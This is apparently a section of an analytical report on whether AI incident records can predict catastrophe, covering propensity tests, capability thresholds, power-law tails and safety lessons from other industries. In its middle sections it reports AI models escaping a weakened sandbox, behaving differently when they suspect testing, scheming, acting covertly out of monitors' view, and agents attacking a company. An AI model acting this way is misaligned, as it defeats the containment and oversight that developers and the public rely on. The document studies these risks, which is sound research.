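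Another of the reviewers' objections is harder to answer. A model too weak to do severe harm itself might still damage the developer's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a more capable successor could exploit the damage. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic describes a similar risk in the documents for its planned stock market listing, where subtle misbehaviour by models that write its code could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. The four conditions would then have to cover several generations of systems together, and testing one model at a time could miss the danger.

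A safety case of this kind also goes out of date quickly. DeepMind's covers a model from 2025, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the argument depends on models lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve, such as situational awareness, which makes a product more useful.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the problem in much the same way. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. One limitation it lists is that abilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow. The first claim became harder to defend in November. According to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), as quoted by the Macedonian news site Denar, Mythos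 5.2 was better at covert action than earlier Claude models on several tests, especially when monitors could not see its reasoning. Anthropic maintains that the model's absolute level of covert capability is still low.

### Tests of what a system would do

Measuring propensity requires a different kind of test, in which a system can misbehave and researchers record whether it does. *SchemeArena* (2026) examines when agents scheme of their own accord and, separately, whether they can carry out a scheme when given guidance. No incident database would show a difference between an agent that could scheme but didn't and one that couldn't. The models in the study, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the setting is artificial, with another language model making up the output of every tool the agents use.

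Anthropic measures propensity with a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything else on a computer. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files that Anthropic had placed outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
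|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A count of incidents has no such denominator. The table also shows that propensity can fall while capability rises, since Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and escaped less than a tenth as often. This counts against forecasts that assume AI agents will keep misbehaving as they do today while becoming more dangerous.

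But the fall may not be entirely real, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from one audit, according to hugobowne's *Overview* of its system card.

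If Mythos 5.2 were still as ready to escape as Mythos 5, and behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios to bring its rate down from 39% to 3.1%. That seems high, and Opus 5.5 scored about as low while voicing suspicion less often, so most of the improvement is probably real, at least in settings like these. But a model may have suspicions it doesn't voice, and nobody has measured how differently these models act when they are sure that nobody is testing them.

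Recognising a test could even make an agent behave worse, because an agent that believes its surroundings aren't real has less reason to hold back. The OpenAI agent that prepared to copy outgoing emails had dismissed the warning signs as a quirk of its test environment.

The scenarios can also produce the behaviour. If a task has no permitted solution, the model must break a rule or fail, and its choice need not reflect any lasting aim. A rate of 39% under those conditions does not mean that Mythos 5 broke out of its restrictions in 39% of ordinary work. But the setting is not far-fetched, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.

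Testers often switch safeguards off, which in effect sets the last term of the four-part model to 1. This is sensible when they want to know what a system can do, but the results are then a poor guide to the products most people use. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and organisations have to apply for it. A capability test of the underlying model applies equally to both, but a would-be attacker would get much less help from Fable. The unfiltered result matters most if someone steals the model or finds a way past the filters.

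### The thresholds developers treat as crossed

Developers act on such tests by setting capability thresholds in advance and adding safeguards when a model reaches one. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than that the models can do so.

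Anthropic now makes the stronger statement about its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 treats the first of its two chemical and biological thresholds as reached. Its current positions, arranged by the source of harm they concern, are these:

| Source | Threshold or risk | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Meaningful help for someone with basic technical training in making a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) | Reached |
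| Misuse | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached |
| Misuse | Complete, autonomous cyber operations with novel attack methods | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Risk of catastrophic harm | "Low", raised from "very low" |
| Misuse and misalignment | AI roughly doubling the pace of AI research | Reached, on expected progress |

The second threshold looks some way off. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on research exercises, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

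Anthropic's system card attributes the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had previously rated the risk no higher than "very low" because controlled tests had not given it enough reason to expect such incidents.

The threshold for AI research concerns how much AI speeds up development. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company, Mowshowitz reports, and the day after releasing Mythos 5.2 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the acceleration it expects from future models, which its rule counts along with observed acceleration. If that expectation is right,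 models could cross the remaining thresholds sooner, leaving less time for incidents to accumulate in between.

Taken at face value, these judgements change how much the record can show about each source. If models have been able to help a novice with a known biological weapon since about 2025, the absence of such an attack since then is slight evidence that willingness, opportunity or failed safeguards are rare. The evidence is weak because the period is short and developers added safeguards at about the same time. Anthropic and DeepMind have argued that their models lack the abilities needed for a takeover. If they are right, the absence of a takeover is no evidence about whether a model would attempt one.

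Developers set these thresholds, run most of the tests and grade the results themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the second biological threshold, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what result would have counted as reaching it. Outside review is still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, worked only from the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises the verdict as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

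## What the statistics of rare events allow one to infer

A catastrophe would be an extreme event, and extreme events do not always come from the source that causes the most incidents. Sources differ in how often they cause incidents and in how quickly those incidents become rarer as severity rises. At high severities, the speed of that decline can matter much more than the total number of incidents.

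### Common events and large events

For many kinds of loss, the larger events roughly follow a power law. If the smallest event has severity 1, the chance that an event is worse than severity s is

P(severity > s) = s^(−a)

where a is a positive number called the exponent. With an exponent of 2, 1 event in 100 is worse than severity 10, and 1 in 10,000 is worse than severity 100. With an exponent of 1, the figures are 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, in which rare, very large events make up more of the total harm.

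To use made-up figures, suppose misuse causes 95% of incidents and has an exponent of 2, while misalignment causes 5% and has an exponent of 1. Misuse incidents worse than s then make up 0.95/s² of all incidents, and misaligned acts worse than s make up 0.05/s. These are equal when s is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A million incidents would divide like this:

| Worse than severity | Misuse | Misalignment | Misalignment's share |
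|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 34% |
| 19 | 2,632 | 2,632 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 50 | 98% |

If the exponents are swapped, so that misuse has the heavier tail, misuse leads at every severity, and its lead grows with severity. Of the million incidents, 950 would be cases of misuse worse than severity 1,000. The expected number of misaligned acts that bad is 0.05, so there would probably be none. Misuse would cause more than 99.99% of the largest events.

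The incident count by source is 95 to 5 in both cases, so one cannot tell from the count alone whether misalignment causes nearly all of the largest events or almost none.

The result depends on how far apart the exponents are. If they differ by 0.5 instead of 1, the two sources cause equally many events worse than severity 361. If they differ by 0.1, that threshold rises to about 6 trillion, and misalignment causes only about 10% of events worse than 1,000. A defender of the record can therefore fairly reply that, without a reason to think the tails differ much, the most common source is the best guess for the largest events too.

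There are reasons to think the tails differ, but they do not all suggest that the same source has the heavier tail. Most recorded misuse is fraud, whose victims can lose little more than they own or can borrow, whereas a pathogen can spread far beyond the first person infected. Misuse therefore probably has no single exponent, and the kind most often recorded may have a much lighter tail than the kind that could cause a catastrophe. The damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its access, which people are still extending.

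Data on severity would help more than counts. In the first version of the example, a record of 1,000 incidents would include about 5 worse than severity 19, and the worst incident would be a misaligned act about 70% of the time. In the swapped version, about 50 incidents would be worse than severity 19, nearly all of them misuse. The worst few incidents are therefore informative even when misaligned acts are rare. In the real record, the clearest misaligned acts have done little damage, which is slight evidence against a heavy tail for misalignment among present systems. But there are few such cases, and the available severity ratings are crude. The record also provides almost no direct evidence about the far tail, since in the first version only about 1 in 20 records of 1,000 incidents would contain any event worse than severity 1,000.

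The heavy tail researchers have measured in AI incident data is in news coverage. *RiskNet* groups about 264,700 news reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of just under five each. The number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law, with most incidents receiving little coverage and a few receiving a great deal. The number of reports measures journalists' interest, and a widely covered incident may have hurt nobody.

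Researchers who need a tail for harm often have to assume one. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated how a regulator might work through a large number of reports about AI risks. They gave potential damage a tail exponent of 3 for reports from ordinary users, 2 for reports from organised public testing, and 1.5 for reports from experts. They chose these values to resemble earlier studies of such reports and did not fit them to recorded harm. That is reasonable for a simulation, but a simulation that assumes these values cannot be evidence of how heavy the real tail is.

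### What a clean record rules out

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and this fact supports a limit on the risk. Suppose there have been n independent trials, each with the same chance p of a catastrophe. The chance that none occurred is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the same each year and years are independent. After n years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred such years would support a limit of about 3% a year, and lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000.

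Capable chatbots have been widely used for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The approximation is too rough for only four years, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit on the annual risk of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Counting the period as 48 months doesn't lower this limit, because it becomes about 6% a month, which compounds to the same 53% a year. The clean record is therefore compatible with any annual risk of catastrophe from zero to about one in two. Few people would put the risk as high as 53%, but they have to base that judgment on other evidence.

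Counting uses instead of years gives a low limit on the risk per use, but next year's total risk also depends on how many uses there will be. People have used AI systems billions of times, and a billion safe uses would support a limit of 3 in a billion on the chance of catastrophe per use. If next year has as many uses as all past years combined, that limit still allows three expected catastrophes. The usage figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* imply that use has been growing about 4.4-fold a year. If that continued, one year would contain about 3.4 times as much use as the three years before it combined, and the limit would allow about 10 expected catastrophes. This is a weakness of the bound and not a forecast, but it means that past safe use guarantees little when use is growing this fast.

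The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so for some dangers a billion conversations with it are closer to one trial than to a billion. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face influenced one another, so they are not 700 separate tests of whether agents attack companies. If each new model is one trial and there have been 30 models, the bound is about 10% per model.

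Conditions have also changed over time. If models before about 2025 could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and only the period since then counts, the relevant record is at most two years long and the upper limit on the annual probability of a biological catastrophe is about 78%. A model released next year may also have abilities that none of the earlier trials covered.

The bound gives no ranking of the sources of harm. Neither misuse nor misalignment has caused a catastrophe, so the same bound applies to both, apart from differences in when each became possible. Ranking them from the absence of catastrophes would require arguing that one source would have given more warning than the other, which is a claim about how the harm develops.

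### Extending the trend

The simplest way to forecast AI harms is to assume that the trend in incidents continues. Cebrian and colleagues did this with the OECD's automated count of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The count averaged about 20 a month in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They used exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones, and drew up three scenarios for 2030:

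- With unchecked adoption, the count passes 2,500 a month.
- With moderate growth, it reaches about 1,000 a month.
- With strong regulation, it declines after 2025 and may fall below the 2024 level.

The scenarios differ mainly in what they assume people will do, and past counts cannot settle that. One of Cebrian and colleagues' own examples shows why. They examined more than 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, from December 2022 to December 2023. In June 2023 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make such prompts less effective, and the number fell. A forecast from the earlier months would have predicted continued growth.

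We could infer little about catastrophe even from a perfect forecast of the number of incidents. Suppose the middle scenario is right and there are 12,000 a year. That forecast would be equally accurate under both versions of the power-law example. But under the first, about 0.6 incidents a year would be worse than severity 1,000, mostly misaligned acts, while under the swapped version about 11 would be, nearly all misuse.

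Counts may still be useful for Cebrian and colleagues' purpose, which was to plan for the number of reports a regulator will have to process, because volume matters more than severity for that.

### A model of sudden jumps

A trend can also mislead when a system changes abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, modelled such changes with catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that describes how a small change in conditions can produce a sudden large change in a system. In this theory, a "catastrophe" is any such jump, whether or not anybody is hurt.

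The model describes the state of an AI system with one number, x, which might stand for how misaligned it is. A second number, α, is a control parameter that varies at random around a critical value, α_c. The assumptions are:

- While α is below α_c, the system stays in a stable state with x near zero, and the loss is zero.
- Once α passes α_c, the safe state disappears or becomes unstable, and the system jumps to a state far from zero.
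- The loss, Y, increases with the distance from zero.
- α has a real chance of landing on either side of α_c.

Perrier's main result is that, for a large loss y,

P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is an offset that shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. To limit the risk, a developer would have to measure α and keep it well below α_c.

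If the model is right, a record of losses gives no warning. Suppose α is normally distributed from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 5. The chance of crossing the threshold on a given day is about 1 in 3.5 million when the average of α is 0, about 2% when the average is 3, and 50% when it is 5. Losses are zero until the first crossing, whether the average has stayed at 0 or has been climbing towards 5. Even if abilities grow gradually, as Shah and colleagues assume, a smooth rise in α can still cause a sudden jump in harm.

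The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than the result suggests. If losses are finite, the chance that a loss exceeds a given size y must fall towards zero as y grows. In Perrier's equation, that chance instead levels off at the chance of crossing the threshold. Taken literally, the equation therefore implies that harm is infinite once the threshold is crossed. It makes more sense as an all-or-nothing model, in which any crossing causes a loss larger than any under consideration.

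Perrier also considers a loss that grows as a power of how far α overshoots the threshold. Here the offset grows with y instead of shrinking. In his working example, the system's distance from zero is proportional to the square root of the overshoot, so doubling the distance takes four times the overshoot. The harm in that example rises continuously from zero rather than jumping. The threshold alone does not produce a heavy tail in this case, because α itself must have one. If large overshoots become exponentially rare, large losses become rare even faster.

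Perrier did not calibrate the model to any data, and he leaves open what α measures. His suggestions include the computing power used in training, how autonomous a system is, and the strength of malicious attacks on its safeguards. Nobody knows whether any of these has a critical value or, if so, what it is. The suggestions cover both misalignment and misuse, so the model does not favour either as the more likely source of catastrophe. The model shows only that the risk can be high despite a long, harmless record.

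### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Insurers care about the same question because they need to set prices before large losses occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the number of incidents seems to be growing much more slowly than use, while the largest losses seem to be getting larger. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis, would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, so it has some interest in the technology looking insurable and its risks looking serious.

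The company built an incident index from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits over generative AI, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combined the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

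The fall persisted when the company left out any one of its data sources. Incidents per use ended at 11% of the 2023 level without the figures for ChatGPT users, and at 31% without the AI Incident Database. But the index has only three yearly data points, and some sources had no figures for 2023. It also adds together very different things, including harms that companies prevented. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, a fall of only about 12% per message.

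Even if incidents per use are falling, the rate of misaligned acts could have multiplied, because the ratio combines all sources of harm and misaligned acts are a very small part of the total. The ratio also does not measure severity. If incidents per use fall to a fifth of their earlier level while the average harm per incident rises tenfold, the harm per use doubles.

The evidence for larger losses comes from a few cases. In 2022 the worst example was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims by Google's AI search feature, and it blamed those claims for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions.

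The largest loss would grow somewhat even if the technology stayed the same, because a larger number of incidents is more likely to include a very bad one. With a tail exponent of 1, the worst of 4,000 incidents will typically be about four times as bad as the worst of 1,000, and with an exponent of 2, about twice as bad. The rise from an airline refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger. However, the insurance analysts picked the examples, and the largest figure is what a plaintiff alleges, so these cases do not establish that the tail has become heavier.

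The analysts' argument about shared dependence is stronger. Models from three developers account for over 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one could hit thousands of companies on the same day. Insurers normally spread their risk by selling many policies, but this fails if all the policyholders suffer losses at once. Such a failure would be a malfunction with a structural cause, and it would not require a hostile user or a misaligned system. The frequency of small malfunctions would not reveal this risk, because it comes from the connections between the companies.

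### Adding events that have not happened

If the record does not contain the events that matter, one option is to imagine them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. The method is meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their procedure aims to move events out of the last group:

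1. One group of people writes a detailed scenario, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it.
2. A separate group, with experience in insurance, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency combines these estimates with estimates for the events that have happened, and publishes the result.
4. The process starts again with a new scenario.

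The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in.

In the model, the expected loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. A scenario that would occur once in 1,000 years and cause $100 billion of damage adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on the record and has a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario anyway will, on average, leave out $80 million of this.

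The calculation assumes that the estimates in step 2 are right on average. The random error that Carpenter and colleagues add to the damage estimates averages out to zero, but everyone involved might share the same mistake, and nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. As a partial answer, Carpenter and colleagues have one group write the scenarios and another make the estimates, so that the estimators can give a frightening story a very low probability. They also discuss how the procedure can do worse than ignoring the scenario if the estimators are the anxious ones.

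The model makes two other strong assumptions. It assumes that one catastrophe does not change the chance of another, whereas the discovery of a new attack method might lead to several attacks in a row. It also assumes that the average damage is finite, but a pure power law with an exponent of 1 has no finite average, because rare, enormous events contribute too much. Real harm has a ceiling, which makes the average finite, but that average depends heavily on the worst events. If severity were measured in deaths, with a minimum of 1 and a ceiling of 8 billion, about half of the expected deaths would come from events that killed more than 90,000 people. Only 1 event in 90,000 would be that bad, so the estimate would depend mainly on events that nobody had seen.

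Another problem with using the method to judge which source is likelier to cause catastrophe is that the result depends on which scenarios people write. A terrorist with a nerve agent is easier to picture than a system that gradually escapes control, so a team might write ten misuse scenarios and two misalignment scenarios, and would then probably find more risk from misuse. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour familiar or dramatic scenarios, and suggest using varied teams. They also point out that a misaligned system might avoid the behaviour that people have prepared for, so some scenarios may need to stay secret. Outsiders would then scrutinise those scenarios less.

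Another way to compensate for missing data is to use data from something similar. Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse where AI-driven robots take over picking goods. An analyst could start with the failure data for ordinary warehouse machines, add a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and update the model as data on the AI robots accumulated.

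This should work well for ordinary failures, which soon generate data, but it works much less well for extreme ones. If ε is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that 500 trials will contain no extreme failure, so the data would barely distinguish ε from zero. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and the shape of the tail. For a warehouse, they can draw on decades of experience with machinery, but it is unclear what comparable process they could use for a catastrophe caused by AI. Pandemics might serve for an engineered pathogen, but a takeover by an AI system has no obvious counterpart.

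### When extrapolation is legitimate

Extrapolating from small events to large ones is sound when the same mechanism produces events of every size, conditions stay stable, and the record contains enough large events to show the shape of the tail. A few other fields nearly meet these conditions, and their records show how much data such extrapolation requires.

Suppose a record contains only 10 events above the size at which the power law begins, and the estimated exponent is 1.5. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, so the 95% range for the exponent is about 0.6 to 2.4. The chance that one of these events is at least 1,000 times the starting size could then be anything from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 19 million. With 1,000 events, the range narrows to about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 60,000. The record of serious AI harms is closer to the 10-event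 case, and it mixes sources that may have different exponents.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) tests how far extrapolation can go in a field with better data. It uses medium-sized losses from cyber incidents, the "kittens", to estimate how often much larger ones would occur. The largest loss in the data is from MOVEit, a 2023 attack in which criminals stole data through a flaw in file-transfer software. The method resamples the data 10,000 times, fits a power law to each sample, and calculates from the fitted curves the average number of years between losses several times as large as MOVEit. It also considers losses 100, 250 and 1,000 times larger than any from 2020 to 2024.

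Resampling shows how uncertain the exponent is if losses follow a power law. It cannot show whether the same curve applies to losses 1,000 times larger than any in the data. The study also compares the power law with a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff. This matters because such curves can look alike for medium-sized losses but give very different probabilities for extreme ones.

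Conditions in this field also change. The paper cites a dataset in which 82% of the economic losses occurred between 1998 and 2004. A curve fitted to those years would have badly overestimated later losses, presumably because both attacks and defences changed.

Extrapolation can be useful even when it is uncertain. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) fits a power law to the largest failures in a local electricity network. It acknowledges that extrapolating beyond the largest recorded blackout is very uncertain, but argues that a rough allowance for worse ones is better than none, because the largest possible blackouts dominate the risk. That argument is convincing for an electricity company, whose large and small blackouts have much in common. It supports taking worse events into account, but not trusting the exact figure.

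The sources of AI harm meet the conditions to different degrees. A fraud that takes one person's savings and one that costs a company millions can use the same fake voice or video, so the record of frauds is a reasonable basis for predicting somewhat larger frauds, but not for predicting a pandemic. Cyberattacks fall in between, because spies and saboteurs have similar skills but different motives.

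Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree about the mechanism behind harms from misaligned agents. If the problem lies mainly in the agents, small and very large harms could have the same cause, and the record would be evidence about both. If it lies mainly in how people set up the tests, the harms it causes would probably stay well short of a catastrophe.

Stable conditions are the hardest requirement to meet for any source. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would increase about 500-fold in three years. Insurers usually start with limited cover and expand it as they collect data on losses, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that this will fail for AI agents because the data would describe systems no longer in use.

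## What other hazards show

In workplace safety, terrorism and nuclear power, people have tried to use decades of records to learn about large events from small ones. Their success has depended largely on whether the small and large events had the same causes.

### Industrial injuries

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, published the best-known claim that small accidents predict large ones. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he worked with around 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones too.

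Critics objected to both Heinrich's ratio and the lesson companies drew from it. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, in a 2002 book, noted that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions without explanation. Nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original files no longer exist. James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, said the triangle had misled companies into working on minor incidents in the hope that major ones would go away. He said some companies with award-winning injury rates had also had terrible accidents.

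Heinrich narrowed the claim. According to the blog post *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016), the 1959 edition of his book applied the ratio only to similar incidents with similar causes, involving the same person. By that rule, a company can learn about serious falls from minor falls, but not about explosions.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 slips and cuts a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is fatal, and 50 incidents with high-pressure equipment, of which 1 in 10 is fatal. Slips and cuts make up 95% of the incidents but cause only 1 of the 6 expected deaths. If the company halves them, total incidents fall by 48% but expected deaths fall by only 8%. A manager who looked at the total and not the causes would think the factory had become almost twice as safe.

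Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* describes a similar criticism from the Campbell Institute, a workplace-safety organisation. Heinrich's triangle groups together all accidents that injure nobody, although some could have ended much worse than others. A spanner that falls from a scaffold and just misses somebody could have killed them, while a trip on a level floor probably could not have.

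### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent review, and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired it.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, can cause fires and explosions that kill many people at once. BP had worked on personal safety and greatly improved its injury rates. It then took those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel said this created a "false sense of confidence".

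The injury figures were probably a sound measure of injuries, but it was a mistake to use them as evidence about explosions, which have different causes. Other small events would have been more relevant. The Baker panel found that BP did not make sure its five US refineries complied on time with its own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and the investigation of near misses. Texas City also had two fatal incidents in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board later called on BP to use new safety indicators.

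One company's experience shows that the most common kind of accident can become rarer while a much worse kind remains likely. It cannot show how often injury rates are misleading. The right indicators are also easier to pick after an explosion than before one, and the Baker panel did not investigate what caused this one.

The Baker panel also warned that when years pass without a major accident, people can forget what the safety systems are for and let them deteriorate. Statistical limits on risk based on a clean record assume that the risk stays constant, but a clean record may raise the risk by making people careless.

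### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism is a better case for learning from small events. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack in the modern record. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 to test whether 9/11 was a different kind of event, one that the record of ordinary bombings and shootings could not have foreshadowed.

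They removed the 2001 attack on New York from the data, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times and fitted a power law to each sample, using only attacks that killed at least 10 people. The exponent was about 1.4. The fitted curves gave each deadly attack about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is

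1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30%

The estimated chance of an attack this large depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. A lognormal curve gave 11%, another curve gave 19%, and a power law whose starting size could vary gave 35%. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which was right, so they put the chance at 11–35%. Even at 11%, an attack on this scale was not a freak event. They got a similar result from data that stopped in 1998, so the estimate does not depend on data from 2001.

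So small attacks did carry information about a very large one. But domestic attacks, though far more common than international ones (those in which the attacker and target came from different countries), contributed much less to the risk of a very large attack. International attacks made up only 12% of the database, but their distribution had a much heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.9. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of at least one international attack on the scale of New York. This exceeds their 30% estimate for all attacks together because they fitted the curves separately, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

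Sorting the same attacks by weapon gives the opposite result. Explosives, a common weapon, contributed most to the chance of a very large attack. Chemical and biological attacks had a heavier tail, meaning that extreme sizes were relatively more likely, but they were so rare at every size that they contributed less. Ranking the sources of a hazard by incident count could therefore give a right or wrong answer, depending on how the incidents are divided.

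Gentry White (2013), in a *Discussion* of the estimate, objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that attack sizes follow a surprisingly regular pattern, given how much each attack depends on local circumstances. They took this as a sign that small attacks can support accurate estimates for large ones, but they could not explain the pattern, so it is hard to know what would make it stop holding.

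Future risk is harder to estimate than past risk because the number of attacks can change so much. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11 if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, and 64–94% if there were about 10,000.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have too few serious accidents to fit a curve to, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses how close each small event came to becoming a serious one. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), an expert committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

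The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method:

1. Plant operators report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC.
2. Reviewers discard the reports that meet none of their criteria for a potentially serious event, about 85% of the total.
3. For most of the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, which contains the sequences of failures that would damage the reactor core and their probabilities. They change the model to match what went wrong.
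4. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage, or the amount by which a fault raised that probability while it lasted.

An event that scores at least 1 in a million usually counts as a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If neither starts, staff restore power too late 1 time in 10. The chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 25,000. If one generator is already broken, the chance is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. In both cases a generator probably starts and nobody is hurt, so a tally of incidents would count them equally, even though the second is 50 times as dangerous.

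Some near misses had a high estimated chance of damaging a reactor core. In 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators cooled the core by other means. The NRC puts the chance that the core would have been damaged at 0.4. In 1978 a failed power supply at Rancho Seco in California left operators with misleading instruments, and the NRC puts the chance of core damage in that event at 0.3.

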